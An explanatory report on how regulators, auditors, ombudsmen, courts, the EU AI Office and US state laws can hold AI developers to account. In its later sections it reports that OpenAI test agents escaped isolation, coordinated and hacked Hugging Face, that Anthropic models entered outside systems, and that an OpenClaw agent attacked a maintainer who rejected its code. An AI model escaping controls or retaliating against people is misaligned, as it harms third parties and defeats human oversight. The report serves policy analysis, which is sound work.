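# Regulators, ombudsmen and independent auditors: institutions that can hold AI developers to account

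## What it takes to hold an AI developer to account

An AI developer is a company that builds AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. When a model contributes to harm, several kinds of institution may hold its developer to account. Regulators are public bodies with legal power to supervise companies and enforce rules against them. Testing institutes run evaluations, which are tests of what a model does or can do. Auditors check a company's claims and practices against a stated standard, using evidence the public cannot see. Ombudsmen investigate complaints from individuals free of charge. Courts decide lawsuits brought by private people or public authorities. Most of these institutions are older than AI, but much of the law that applies them to AI developers is new. The European Union's enforcement powers over general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks and go into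 many products, began only in August 2026.

### The parts of accountability

In everyday political talk "accountability" often means little more than good conduct. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), gave it a narrower sense that researchers on AI have since taken up. Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, treats accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, the forum being the body to which the actor owes an account. A relation qualifies when it meets seven conditions:

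1. an actor and a forum stand in a relationship;
2. the actor has an obligation to come forward;
3. it must explain and justify;
4. what it explains is its own conduct;
5. the forum can ask questions;
6. the forum can pass judgement;
7. the actor may face consequences.

Bovens had European public bodies in mind, and the second condition, a duty to give an account, is harder to meet with a company. A minister answers to parliament as part of the job, but a developer owes an account only where a statute, a contract or a lawsuit creates the duty. Bovens also counts obligations that an organisation takes on itself, such as a voluntary audit, but a developer can withdraw from these.

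Scholars have argued most about the seventh condition, that the actor may face consequences. Bovens considers it necessary because without it the actor is merely handing over information, while others think that reporting and debate are enough. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies the same test to AI and illustrates it with Magna Carta. In 1215 the English barons were to elect 25 of their number, any four of whom could bring a grievance to the king and demand redress, backed by military force. Kun adds one more stage for AI, a change to the system itself, since the point of questioning past conduct is to improve future conduct.

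Bovens preferred the word "consequences" to "sanctions". Ombudsmen in many countries get things put right even though they cannot punish anyone, and a consequence may come from a different body than the one that asked the questions. For instance, an audit office exposes waste, and parliament then puts pressure on the minister. On this view, a testing institute that cannot fine a developer may still help hold it to account, as long as somebody with power acts on the institute's findings.

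Three neighbouring ideas are easy to confuse with accountability, and each can occur alone.

*Transparency* means that information is open to view. A developer might publish a hundred pages on how it tested a new model. Anyone can read them, but readers have no right to have their questions answered. Nobody has to act on what a company discloses either, as Brown (2023) points out in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, written for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body.

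*Responsibility* means having had a part in what happened, or a duty to prevent it. According to Edelson PC (2026), a law firm that represents people suing OpenAI, OpenAI has acknowledged that it did not alert police about a ChatGPT user who later carried out a shooting. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised publicly in the week before the lawsuits began. He accepted some responsibility by apologising, but this gave nobody the power to question him, which was the purpose of the lawsuits.

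*Legal liability* is a legal duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty. Under strict liability, an injured person does not have to prove that the maker was careless. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the revised EU Product Liability Directive extends this rule to makers of defective software. A software company that settles such a claim on confidential terms pays what it owes without explaining its conduct to anyone.

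### Developers, deployers and the person at the end

Bovens's definition requires an identifiable actor, but AI products usually involve several. The developer builds the model. A deployer is an organisation that uses the model in a product or a decision, whether it adapts the model for sale or applies it to its own customers. The product or decision then affects a person, who often did not choose to use AI.

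In a hypothetical case, a bank decides on loans using an assistant it bought from a software firm, which built it on a developer's general-purpose model. The assistant wrongly turns down an applicant. When she complains, the bank replies that it bought the product in good faith and cannot inspect how it works. The software firm blames the model. The developer says it did not know anyone was using its model for lending.

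All three replies may be true, and *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) explains why. Developers know their models' weaknesses but not how customers will use them, while the organisations using the models know the use but may never learn of the weaknesses. Commercial secrecy stops firms from passing knowledge down the supply chain, and some risks appear only when components from several firms interact. Researchers use the term "accountability horizon" for a firm's limited view beyond its own contract partners, a problem that *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) also discusses. General-purpose models make this problem worse. With older systems built for one task, developer and deployer often worked together on a purpose they both understood. According to *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025), a general-purpose model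 puts more distance between the developer's work and the eventual harm, with more specialised companies in between.

Bovens calls the general difficulty the problem of many hands. His simplest remedy is to treat the whole organisation as the actor, so that a forum does not have to work out which official did what. This works inside a single company but does not settle which of three companies should answer the loan applicant.

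The law can assign roles in advance. The EU AI Act distinguishes "providers", who develop models or systems, from "deployers", who use the systems. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that a company further down the chain becomes the provider if it changes a system's purpose so that the system falls into the Act's high-risk class. The original provider must then cooperate with it. Reed and colleagues would go further and divide duties according to each company's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm, with the regulated firm (the bank, in the invented case) still answering first. Microsoft funded their research, though the proposal would bring suppliers such as Microsoft further into regulation.

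A developer can also blame the user. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had killed himself, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had guided him through tying a noose. In November OpenAI denied that the chatbot caused his death and argued that it had directed him to help more than 100 times, the insurance trade publication Carrier Management (2025) reported. In its filing, quoted by Futurism, the company blamed the harm on Raine's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of the product. The family's lawyer replied that OpenAI "tries to find fault in everyone else". Responsibility was disputed even though OpenAI had both developed the model and supplied the finished product, with no other company between it and the user.

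Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, ask whether some arrangements rule out accountability. They call this "constitutive unaccountability", meaning that nobody is available who could explain the conduct, submit to judgement and bear the consequences. They drew the conditions for it from 15 earlier papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, originally held for a broader project, and sorted these conditions into nine categories and 20 themes. Diffusion of responsibility between companies came up repeatedly. One engineer compared AI developers with Boeing blaming a supplier, and imagined the excuse: "I am just using someone else's component."

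The study calls enforcing consequences, the last of Bovens's conditions, "the critical bottleneck" once someone has diagnosed where accountability fails. This is a judgement from its discussion and not one of its 20 themes, so it carries less weight than a measured finding. In the interviews, more passages concerned unclear or unknown rules (58) than actors whom no sanction can reach (21), although the study cautions that such counts do not measure how common a problem is. Some interviewees who said that sanctions were impossible were also talking about the software. One observed that nobody can put an algorithm in jail. That is true, but developers are companies, and a court can fine them.

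The study's test case was OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own). An OpenClaw agent published a personal attack on a volunteer who maintains a widely used software library after he rejected its code. For more than a week, nobody could identify the person running the agent. The software's licence disclaimed all liability, and the open-source community could condemn the attack but had nobody to impose consequences on. Nguyen and colleagues found 17 of their 20 conditions in this case, though they accept that the system's autonomy may have inflated the score. They also argue that new rules, redesigned liability or different incentives would remove most of the conditions. If a developer can be identified, then, whether it faces consequences depends mostly on which institution has the power to impose them.

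### Five jobs and who can do them

Some institution must first *set a standard* for conduct. Twenty of the interview passages in the Nguyen study concerned practitioners who had no contact with the standards meant for them. An institution must then *obtain information*, including what the developer would rather keep private, *judge conduct* against the standard, and be able to *impose consequences*. Finally, someone should *give redress*, which is whatever puts things right for the person harmed, such as a correction, an apology or compensation. Redress is a separate job because a fine usually goes to the state, so the bank in the invented case could pay a large fine and the applicant would still have no loan.

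Work on AI policy has often focused on information. A 2024 report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) covered disclosure and evaluation at length but consequences only briefly. NTIA's *Using Accountability Inputs* (2024) lists three routes by which information could lead to consequences: liability, regulatory enforcement and the market.

The table gives the usual powers of each institution. Particular statutes add to them or take some away.

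| Institution | Set a standard | Obtain information | Judge conduct | Impose consequences | Give redress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Often, through rules and guidance | Yes, by legal order | Yes | Yes: fines, orders, limits on a product | Sometimes, but seldom compensation for individuals |
| Testing institute | Voluntary standards only | Mostly what developers agree to share | Assesses the model more than the company | No | No |
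| Auditor | No, applies an existing one | As far as law or contract gives access | Yes, against the stated standard | No, but others may act on the findings | No |
| Ombudsman | Indirectly, through published decisions | Yes, about the complaint | Yes, case by case | Usually only publicity and recommendations | Yes: recommends a remedy, or in some schemes orders one |
| Court | Through precedent, within existing law | Yes, once a case is under way | Yes, with binding force | Yes: damages, penalties, injunctions | Yes, for claimants who win |

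The row for testing institutes follows Hilbert's *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026). The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute develop benchmarks and evaluate models, but they cannot set conditions on a model's release or order a recall. US regulators of medicines, aviation and consumer finance have such powers, but only within their own fields, and Hilbert finds no authority that covers the areas between those fields.

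### Courts as the fallback

A court can do part of each of the five jobs, and it can start without a new AI statute. The person harmed can decide to sue without waiting for an official to take an interest. Public authorities can sue too. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight US state attorneys general filed separate suits against OpenAI in October 2026.

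Courts can also allow claims against companies that supplied the technology behind a product. In a case over a teenager's suicide after conversations with a Character.AI chatbot, Google had not deployed the product but remained a defendant because it had allegedly contributed the underlying technology while knowing the risks. Hilbert cites this as one of several US cases in which judges have applied older law to new technology. In another, about social media, the judge distinguished a platform's design decisions from its publishing decisions, because federal law protects only the latter. The jury awarded damages against Meta and Google.

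Hilbert also describes the limits of lawsuits. When one company supplies data, another trains the model and a third deploys it, a claimant struggles to prove how much of the harm each caused. To prove negligence, the claimant must show what the developer should have done differently, but the evidence is inside a system that outsiders cannot inspect. Hilbert proposes presuming a defect when an AI system causes a foreseeable kind of harm, so that the company must prove it took adequate care. In product liability cases, courts also traditionally look for a defect at the time of sale, but an AI product may go wrong after later changes.

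Holding a developer to account in court also takes time. In February 2026, six months after the Raine family sued OpenAI, a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 wrongful-death suits against the company and paused them until the court assigned a trial judge (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). The number of suits had grown to 33 by 1 December (Focal News, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026).

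A lawsuit can bring change before any verdict. After the Raines sued, OpenAI announced controls that let parents limit how teenagers use ChatGPT and receive alerts when the company judges that a teenager may be in distress. But OpenAI chose those measures itself, and no court had yet ruled on whether they were enough or whether the company had done wrong. About fifteen months after the first suit, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* described relatives who still did not know whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

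## The European AI Office, a regulator that can compel and fine

The European Union's AI Act makes developers answer to a public authority, whereas the families suing OpenAI in San Francisco must first persuade a court that the company owes them an answer. The Act entered into force in 2024. Since 2 August 2026, it has given the European Commission, the EU's executive, the power to question companies that provide general-purpose models, test their models, order changes and impose fines. The Commission exercises these powers through its AI Office. A briefing from the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describes the Office as the only body that may enforce the Act's rules on these models, so a developer does not have to deal with 27 national regulators over the same model.

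The Act defines the Office as a function of the Commission, so it is not a separate agency. SpringLex's *Article 16 Processing the request for assistance* defines any reference to the Office as a reference to the Commission. The Act lets the Office hold talks with developers and evaluate models, while formal requests, orders and fines come from the Commission.

Developers' duties under the AI Act began in August 2025, a year before anyone could enforce them. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, pass information to authorities and to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk", must also deal with risks of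 large-scale harm, including biological and chemical incidents, cyberattacks and AI acting outside human control.

A voluntary code of practice explains how to meet these duties. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed it, but Meta did not (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). A company that doesn't sign has to show by other means that it complies. In its guidelines, the Commission promises signatories more trust and warns other companies to expect more requests for information, in greater detail. Signatories are still subject to all the powers below.

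### From a request to a fine

Under *Article 91* of the Act, the Commission can begin by requesting the documents that the Act requires a developer to keep, and any other information it needs to judge whether the developer complies. The request must give a legal basis, a purpose and a deadline, and must warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer before the request is sent. Lawyers may reply for the developer, which remains responsible for what they send.

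The Act also provides for a scientific panel of 60 independent experts who support the Office and national authorities. The panel cannot compel a developer to provide information, but it can ask the Commission to request information the panel needs for its work. The panel must justify its request, which the Office then assesses.

Article 92 also lets the Office evaluate the model itself. The Office must first consult the AI Board, on which the member states sit. It can then evaluate the model if the information it has gathered is insufficient to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after the scientific panel has issued a formal warning called a "qualified alert". According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the Commission can appoint independent experts to run the evaluation. It can also request access to the model through an API (the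 interface through which other software uses a model) or by other technical means, including source code.

The extent of such access matters because some faults show up only inside a model or in the systems around it. MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* described draft procedural rules that extended access to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and to the infrastructure that hosts it. The Commission adopted its procedural rules for evaluations and fines in 2026, and they are available on EUR-Lex, the EU's official legal database.

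The Commission has more limited access to people. The law firm Orrick (2024) noted that the AI Act gives the Commission no direct power to interview a developer's staff, take statements or inspect premises, although it has such powers under the EU's laws on online platforms and digital markets. The Office may therefore never question an engineer who knows that a safety test went badly, and would learn what the engineer knows only if the company wrote it down or the engineer came forward. Orrick noted an exception when the Commission takes on the powers of a market surveillance authority, the type of body that enforces product rules. This exception may matter more now because the 2026 amendments to the Act made the Office the supervisor of AI products whose maker also developed the underlying model. If Orrick's reading still holds, the Office could have stronger investigative powers over a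 developer's chatbot than over the model inside it.

The European Commission's *Article 93* page lists three kinds of measure the Commission may request from a developer. It may request steps to comply with the basic duties on general-purpose models. It may request measures to reduce a risk, but only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk in the EU. It may also request that the developer restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Act calls these measures requests, but a developer that ignores one risks a fine.

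Here too the Office may start with a structured dialogue. If a developer of a systemic-risk model then offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often end an investigation by promising to change their behaviour, without any finding that they broke the law. This is faster, but it means the Commission never judges the developer's past conduct, and Bovens's definition of accountability includes such a judgement.

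Fines come last, and the European Commission's *Article 101* text caps them at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the maximum for developers with turnover above €500 million. The Commission can fine a developer if it finds that the developer intentionally or negligently broke the Act's rules, left a request for information unanswered or answered it misleadingly, refused access to a model, or ignored a measure under Article 93. Christoph gives a lower maximum, 1% of turnover, for failing to answer or to allow access, but Article 101 sets the same 3% for all four.

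Before fining a developer, the Commission must send it the preliminary findings and hear its response. The Commission must also weigh the nature, gravity and duration of the breach and any commitments the developer made under the code of practice. The developer can then challenge the fine before the Court of Justice of the European Union, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. Orrick adds that companies have a right to respond before other measures too, except in an emergency. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* includes a recital of the Act that also gives developers the procedural rights other companies have under EU product law, where the Act's own protections fall short.

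### The first requests

The Commission used the first of these powers within about three weeks. Published dates for the letters range from 24 August to 1 September 2026. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, gives the date as Monday 24 August. That is consistent with an interview in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on Wednesday 26 August, in which Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. The 1 September date comes from an AFP report in The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), and is the day the Commission confirmed requests it had already sent.

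A Commission spokesman said that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received information requests, as Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The Commission repeated the figure on 1 September. But not all of them had to answer the same questions. Euractiv links the figure of 30 to copyright and describes the safety questions as a separate set for leading developers, while Mätzler reports that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their extra duties. The Commission has not disclosed how many companies had to answer questions on safety.

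Virkkunen said that, on safety, the Commission asked developers how they protect their models, both digitally and physically, against theft by people or AI. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The answers would let the Office compare each developer's actual practice with its public promises.

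The copyright questions went to developers that had not published the required summary of training data or had not answered earlier informal enquiries. The letters legally obliged these developers to answer. Euractiv had previously found that many developers gave only sketchy information about their training data, or none.

Some large developers may not have received a letter. Virkkunen said the Commission had left out some providers because it had already been in close dialogue with them for months. The Commission did not name the recipients. It confirmed recent contacts with OpenAI and Anthropic about cybersecurity but did not disclose whether either company had been sent a letter, according to *More than 30 AI companies were covered*, a report that drew on the Commission and the Italian news agency ANSA.

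In July, OpenAI acknowledged that its models had broken out of a security test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for programmers, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations. Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reported that by the end of that month Commission officials were in talks with both companies. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that by mid-October the EU was investigating both companies over these incidents. No fine or order to withdraw a model had become public by early December.

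### How outsiders can alert the Office

A regulator with few staff depends on outsiders to notice problems, and the Office has opened three channels for reporting them. The Commission promises to treat submissions through all three confidentially.

- *Complaints.* Any person or organisation can report an alleged breach by a provider of AI systems that the Office supervises.
- *Whistleblowers.* People who work with a provider of AI systems or general-purpose models can securely report possible violations.
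- *Downstream companies.* A firm that builds a product on someone else's general-purpose model can report the model's developer.

The third channel would suit the software firm in the earlier loan case. If the model's developer had withheld documentation the firm needed, the firm could report this to the Office, which could then demand the documents. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高 [Gao Ya], 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, lists technical documentation, copyright policy and cybersecurity among the subjects such a report can cover. A firm that depends on the developer for its product may hesitate to use the channel, even if promised confidentiality.

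The rejected applicant has fewer options. The complaint tool is for AI systems under the Office's supervision, and the lending assistant is not one of them because the company that made it did not develop the underlying model. She would have to turn to a national authority. Even a successful complaint to the Office would lead at most to enforcement against the company, since none of the powers in Articles 91 to 93 or 101 includes compensation for the complainant.

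### What national authorities do

Under the Act, the Office supervises models, while national market surveillance authorities supervise most of the systems that companies build with them. The Office also supervises a system when the same company provides both the system and its model, or when the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. The 2026 amendments, known as the digital omnibus on AI, also changed the timetable.

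| Rules | Main enforcer | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on general-purpose models | AI Office | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| Banned practices and transparency: systems from the model's own developer, or in very large platforms | AI Office | Enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| Banned practices and transparency: most other systems | National authorities | Enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
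| Systems that EU institutions use | European Data Protection Supervisor | Enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | Mostly national authorities | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems inside regulated products | Mostly national authorities | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |

High-risk systems are those that the Act regulates most strictly because of their use, for example in education, the administration of justice or checking whether a person is creditworthy. In the loan case, the high-risk rules would therefore not apply to the bank and its supplier until December 2027. The amendments also strengthened the Act by banning AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or explicit content showing a person without their consent. This ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

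Member states had until 2 August 2025 to tell the Commission which national body would be their single point of contact for market surveillance. By March 2026 only eight of the 27 had done so, according to figures from the European Parliament's research service that Gao cites. Some of the other 19 may have had a working authority without notifying a contact point, but a foreign company or a complainant could not easily tell whom to approach. Postponing the high-risk rules gives these states more time, but they are already responsible for transparency and banned practices.

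The division also causes practical problems when a fault could lie in either the model or the product. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that AI agents blur the boundary between national authorities and the Office, which could delay intervention. For example, if a travel company's booking agent starts making purchases that customers never approved, a national authority can investigate the company. But if the cause is in the underlying model, the authority has to ask the Commission to use its powers against the model's developer. If the developer had sold the same agent under its own name, the Office could have examined both the model and the product from the start.

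### A developer that stalls

The enforcement sequence works best with a developer that wants to cooperate. A harder case would be a hypothetical company outside Europe with €2 billion in annual turnover. It sells access to an advanced model in the EU and has a representative there, as the Act requires of foreign providers. When the Commission asks for its safety tests, the company keeps the model on sale, replies a month late with half of the documents, and claims the rest are trade secrets.

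The Act applies to anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU, so the company's location does not protect it in law. Stan (2026) emphasises in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that refusing a request for information is itself an offence. The Commission could therefore fine the company up to €60 million for the incomplete answer alone, without first proving that the model is dangerous.

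In practice, the Commission would probably send a second request before fining a company that did not reply. Euractiv describes a second request as the step that exposes a silent company to a fine. Article 101 does not require one, but Mätzler reports that the August letters were titled "Simple request for information", a term that recalls EU competition law. Under competition law, a company does not have to answer a simple request and can be fined only for answering it falsely, but it must answer a request made by formal decision. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, developers must answer both. A second letter would still help the Commission, because a company that has twice failed to send a clearly described document will find it hard to deny negligence.

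The Commission could also evaluate the model, since insufficient information is one of the two grounds for doing so. Because the model is on sale, the Office's experts could test its behaviour much as a customer would. They would need the company's cooperation to see its internal test results or security arrangements, and the company could delay this too.

Withdrawal would put much more pressure on the company than a fine, but the Act doesn't make clear when the Commission can use it. Article 93 allows measures to reduce systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised serious concern, so a company that obstructs the evaluation also delays the evidence against it. The article doesn't set that condition for restricting or withdrawing a model, and requires only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate". The Commission could argue that nobody should sell an advanced model while hiding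 its safety tests. The company would reply that withdrawing a model over missing paperwork is disproportionate. The Commission has the better argument if the missing documents concern a serious risk, but its case is weaker if they concern, say, a summary of training data.

The preliminary findings, the company's response and a possible court case all take time, and the Act does not suspend sales in the meantime. Many regulators discourage delay with periodic penalties that grow until the company complies. Article 101 mentions such payments in its rule on calculating amounts, but the power it grants is to impose fines. The Commission can consider the length of the breach when it sets a fine, so stalling may increase the amount. The company may still profit from stalling if its European sales during the delay earn it more than €60 million.

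The case would be even harder if the company had no assets in Europe, because the Commission could struggle to collect the fine and would have to rely on the company's wish to keep its European customers. It would also be harder if the company had published the model's weights, because withdrawing the model would end official distribution but leave existing copies in use.

### Is the Office too passive?

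Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face intrusion from a company's blog post, as Gao reports. Benifei urged the Office to use its powers more actively. In May, before the powers took effect, Christoph had similarly warned that if the Office relied on informal contacts and accepted vague assurances in its structured dialogues, developers would conclude that it wanted to avoid confrontation and would invest less in complying.

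The Commission disputes this account. According to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, an official told reporters on 31 July that both companies had informed the Commission of the incidents before they became public. The official did not rule out more formal steps. Commission staff may well have known about the incidents when members of the Parliament did not, in which case Benifei's complaint is about who gets told. Virkkunen later wrote that the Commission was "ready to take all necessary steps" to make companies comply. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it took the incidents very seriously and was in close contact with the companies, but he gave no details of the discussions.

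The Commission has a good defence of its speed. It could not compel anyone in July because its powers began on 2 August, and it sent its first requests three weeks later with a unit of 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Christoph's comparison with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, also supports patience. The Commission opened formal proceedings against X within months of that law's first duties taking effect, but fined nobody in the first year.

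The criticism is stronger on openness. In the platform cases the Commission named the companies and published preliminary findings, and Christoph argues that other platforms began to take the law more seriously as a result. But the public does not know which developers had to answer the August requests, what they replied or whether the replies were adequate. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of how a developer protects its models would help thieves. This does not justify withholding the names of companies that failed to publish a training-data summary, because anyone can check whether a company has published one.

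Even a more determined AI Office might be unable to act on some of the conduct that worries its critics, because the Act may not cover it. Euronews reported doubts about whether the Act applies to models that escape from a testing environment. A company counts as a provider only if it places a model on the market, and a model still being tested inside the company does not clearly meet that condition. The Commission could answer that a developer with other models on the market is already a provider, and that its duty to manage systemic risk should extend to what happens in its laboratories. If the Court of Justice rejected that reading, the Office could not act on such an escape until lawmakers changed the Act.

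## State offices and attorneys general in the United States

The European Commission can both question a developer and fine it. The United States has no federal body with such powers over AI models. In the three states that have passed laws on the most advanced models, a state office receives reports from developers. If a developer breaks the law, the attorney general, the state's chief lawyer, has to sue and persuade a court to impose a penalty.

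The laws are California's SB 53, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) and Illinois's SB 315. Only California's, which took effect on 1 January 2026, is in force. The other two take effect on 1 January 2027.

All three laws were shaped by the failure of an earlier California bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Critics had attacked it for creating new liability and for requiring developers to build in a way to shut their models down. Newsom signed SB 53 a year later. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described it as a lighter measure that lets companies fill in the requirements as they work out good practice. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature rewrite it. She objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's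 *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The final version, which she signed in March 2026, is much closer to SB 53. Illinois adopted the same template in July.

### What developers must report

The laws apply to "frontier models", those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. They focus on catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be one of the kinds listed in the laws, such as expert help with a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control. The suicides behind the San Francisco lawsuits fall outside this definition because each case concerns the death of one person.

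Every developer of a frontier model must publish a short report when it releases a new one, and must tell the state about "critical safety incidents". A large frontier developer, whose revenue together with that of its affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, must also publish and follow a safety framework on ten topics. The topics include how the company decides that a model's capabilities are dangerous, protects unreleased models from theft, and manages risks from models that its own staff use. The company must also send the state summaries of those internal risks, normally every three months.

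The table compares the three laws as given in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The Illinois dates also draw on Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
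|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | In force | Enacted, effective 1 January 2027 | Enacted, effective 1 January 2027; framework duty from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
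| Registration of large developers | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Who can sue under the law | Attorney general only | Attorney general only | Attorney general only |
| Highest penalty in court | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Under these laws, any frontier developer must report an incident, but the attorney general can seek a penalty only from a large one. A start-up with billions from investors but little revenue would not count as large, so it could train a frontier model, conceal an accident and face no penalty.

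Computing power is also an imperfect measure of danger, because developers may learn to train equally capable models with less of it. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and send its first recommendations to the legislature by 1 January 2027.

A developer breaks the law if it fails to report an incident, misleads people about the risk or departs from its own framework, but the incident itself is not a violation. The definition of an incident is also narrow. Three of the four kinds require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth is a model using deception to get round its developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

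OpenAI's accident in July 2026, when its models hacked Hugging Face, would be hard to classify. Most of the AI agents involved ran on an unreleased OpenAI research model (Narayan, 2026, *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*). OpenAI was testing their hacking ability and had switched off the usual safeguards. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face together. If nobody was hurt, only the fourth kind of incident could apply. OpenAI could argue that the agents exploited a technical gap without deceiving anyone. California could answer that the agents subverted OpenAI's controls, and that OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not escape. Both readings are defensible, so a developer in this position could decide in good faith that it had nothing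 to report.

### From the office to the attorney general

Developers may report more frankly to an office that cannot seek penalties, but that office needs to pass serious reports to one that can. Illinois sends every incident report to both the agency and the attorney general. New York's office must consider forwarding reports to the attorney general. California's Office of Emergency Services may share reports with other state agencies but does not have to, so the attorney general might never see a report that would justify a lawsuit.

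California's attorney general can also get information from developers' own employees. SB 53 forbids a developer to retaliate against employees who work on critical safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. A large developer must also give these employees a way to report anonymously inside the company and send anyone who does so monthly updates on its investigation.

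Even a successful lawsuit would have limited effects. None of the three laws provides for an order to withdraw a model, which the Commission can seek in Europe, and none gives injured people a right to sue for a breach. New York's law preserves any rights they have under other laws, along with a large developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm, so the dispute over blame in the Raine case could arise here too.

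### New York's two new bodies

New York has put its Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) in the Department of Financial Services, which is best known for supervising banks and insurers. Governor Hochul announced the office as part of a broader technology agenda, described in the National Law Review's *New York Governor Unveils New AI Agenda* (2026). The law firm Alston & Bird notes that the department now has authority over large AI developers that have nothing to do with finance. Its experience with financial companies may still be useful. Narayan proposes that New York share confidential safety reports with other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already have. This would not require a new law.

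DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026. From 1 January, a large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York only if it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs. The statement gives the company's names, addresses and three contacts. A privately held company must also list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did so in the previous five years.

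In New York, DIGIT can enforce the registration rules itself, without the attorney general. It can fine a company $1,000 a day for a missing or false statement, after giving notice and holding a hearing, and it publishes a list of the companies that have filed, according to PolicyRisk, which tracks legislation. But only the attorney general can sue a registered company for lying about the safety of its model.

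DIGIT may also adopt regulations to implement the Act, according to IRMI, a publisher on risk and insurance. New York can therefore clarify what it expects of developers without waiting for the legislature, as long as it stays within the Act. By contrast, California's SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services make regulations only about which federal reporting rules it will accept in place of its own.

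The office is still very small. Hochul announced its first full-time employee on 21 September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who previously led compliance at an AI security company, will oversee the introduction of the RAISE Act as DIGIT's deputy director.

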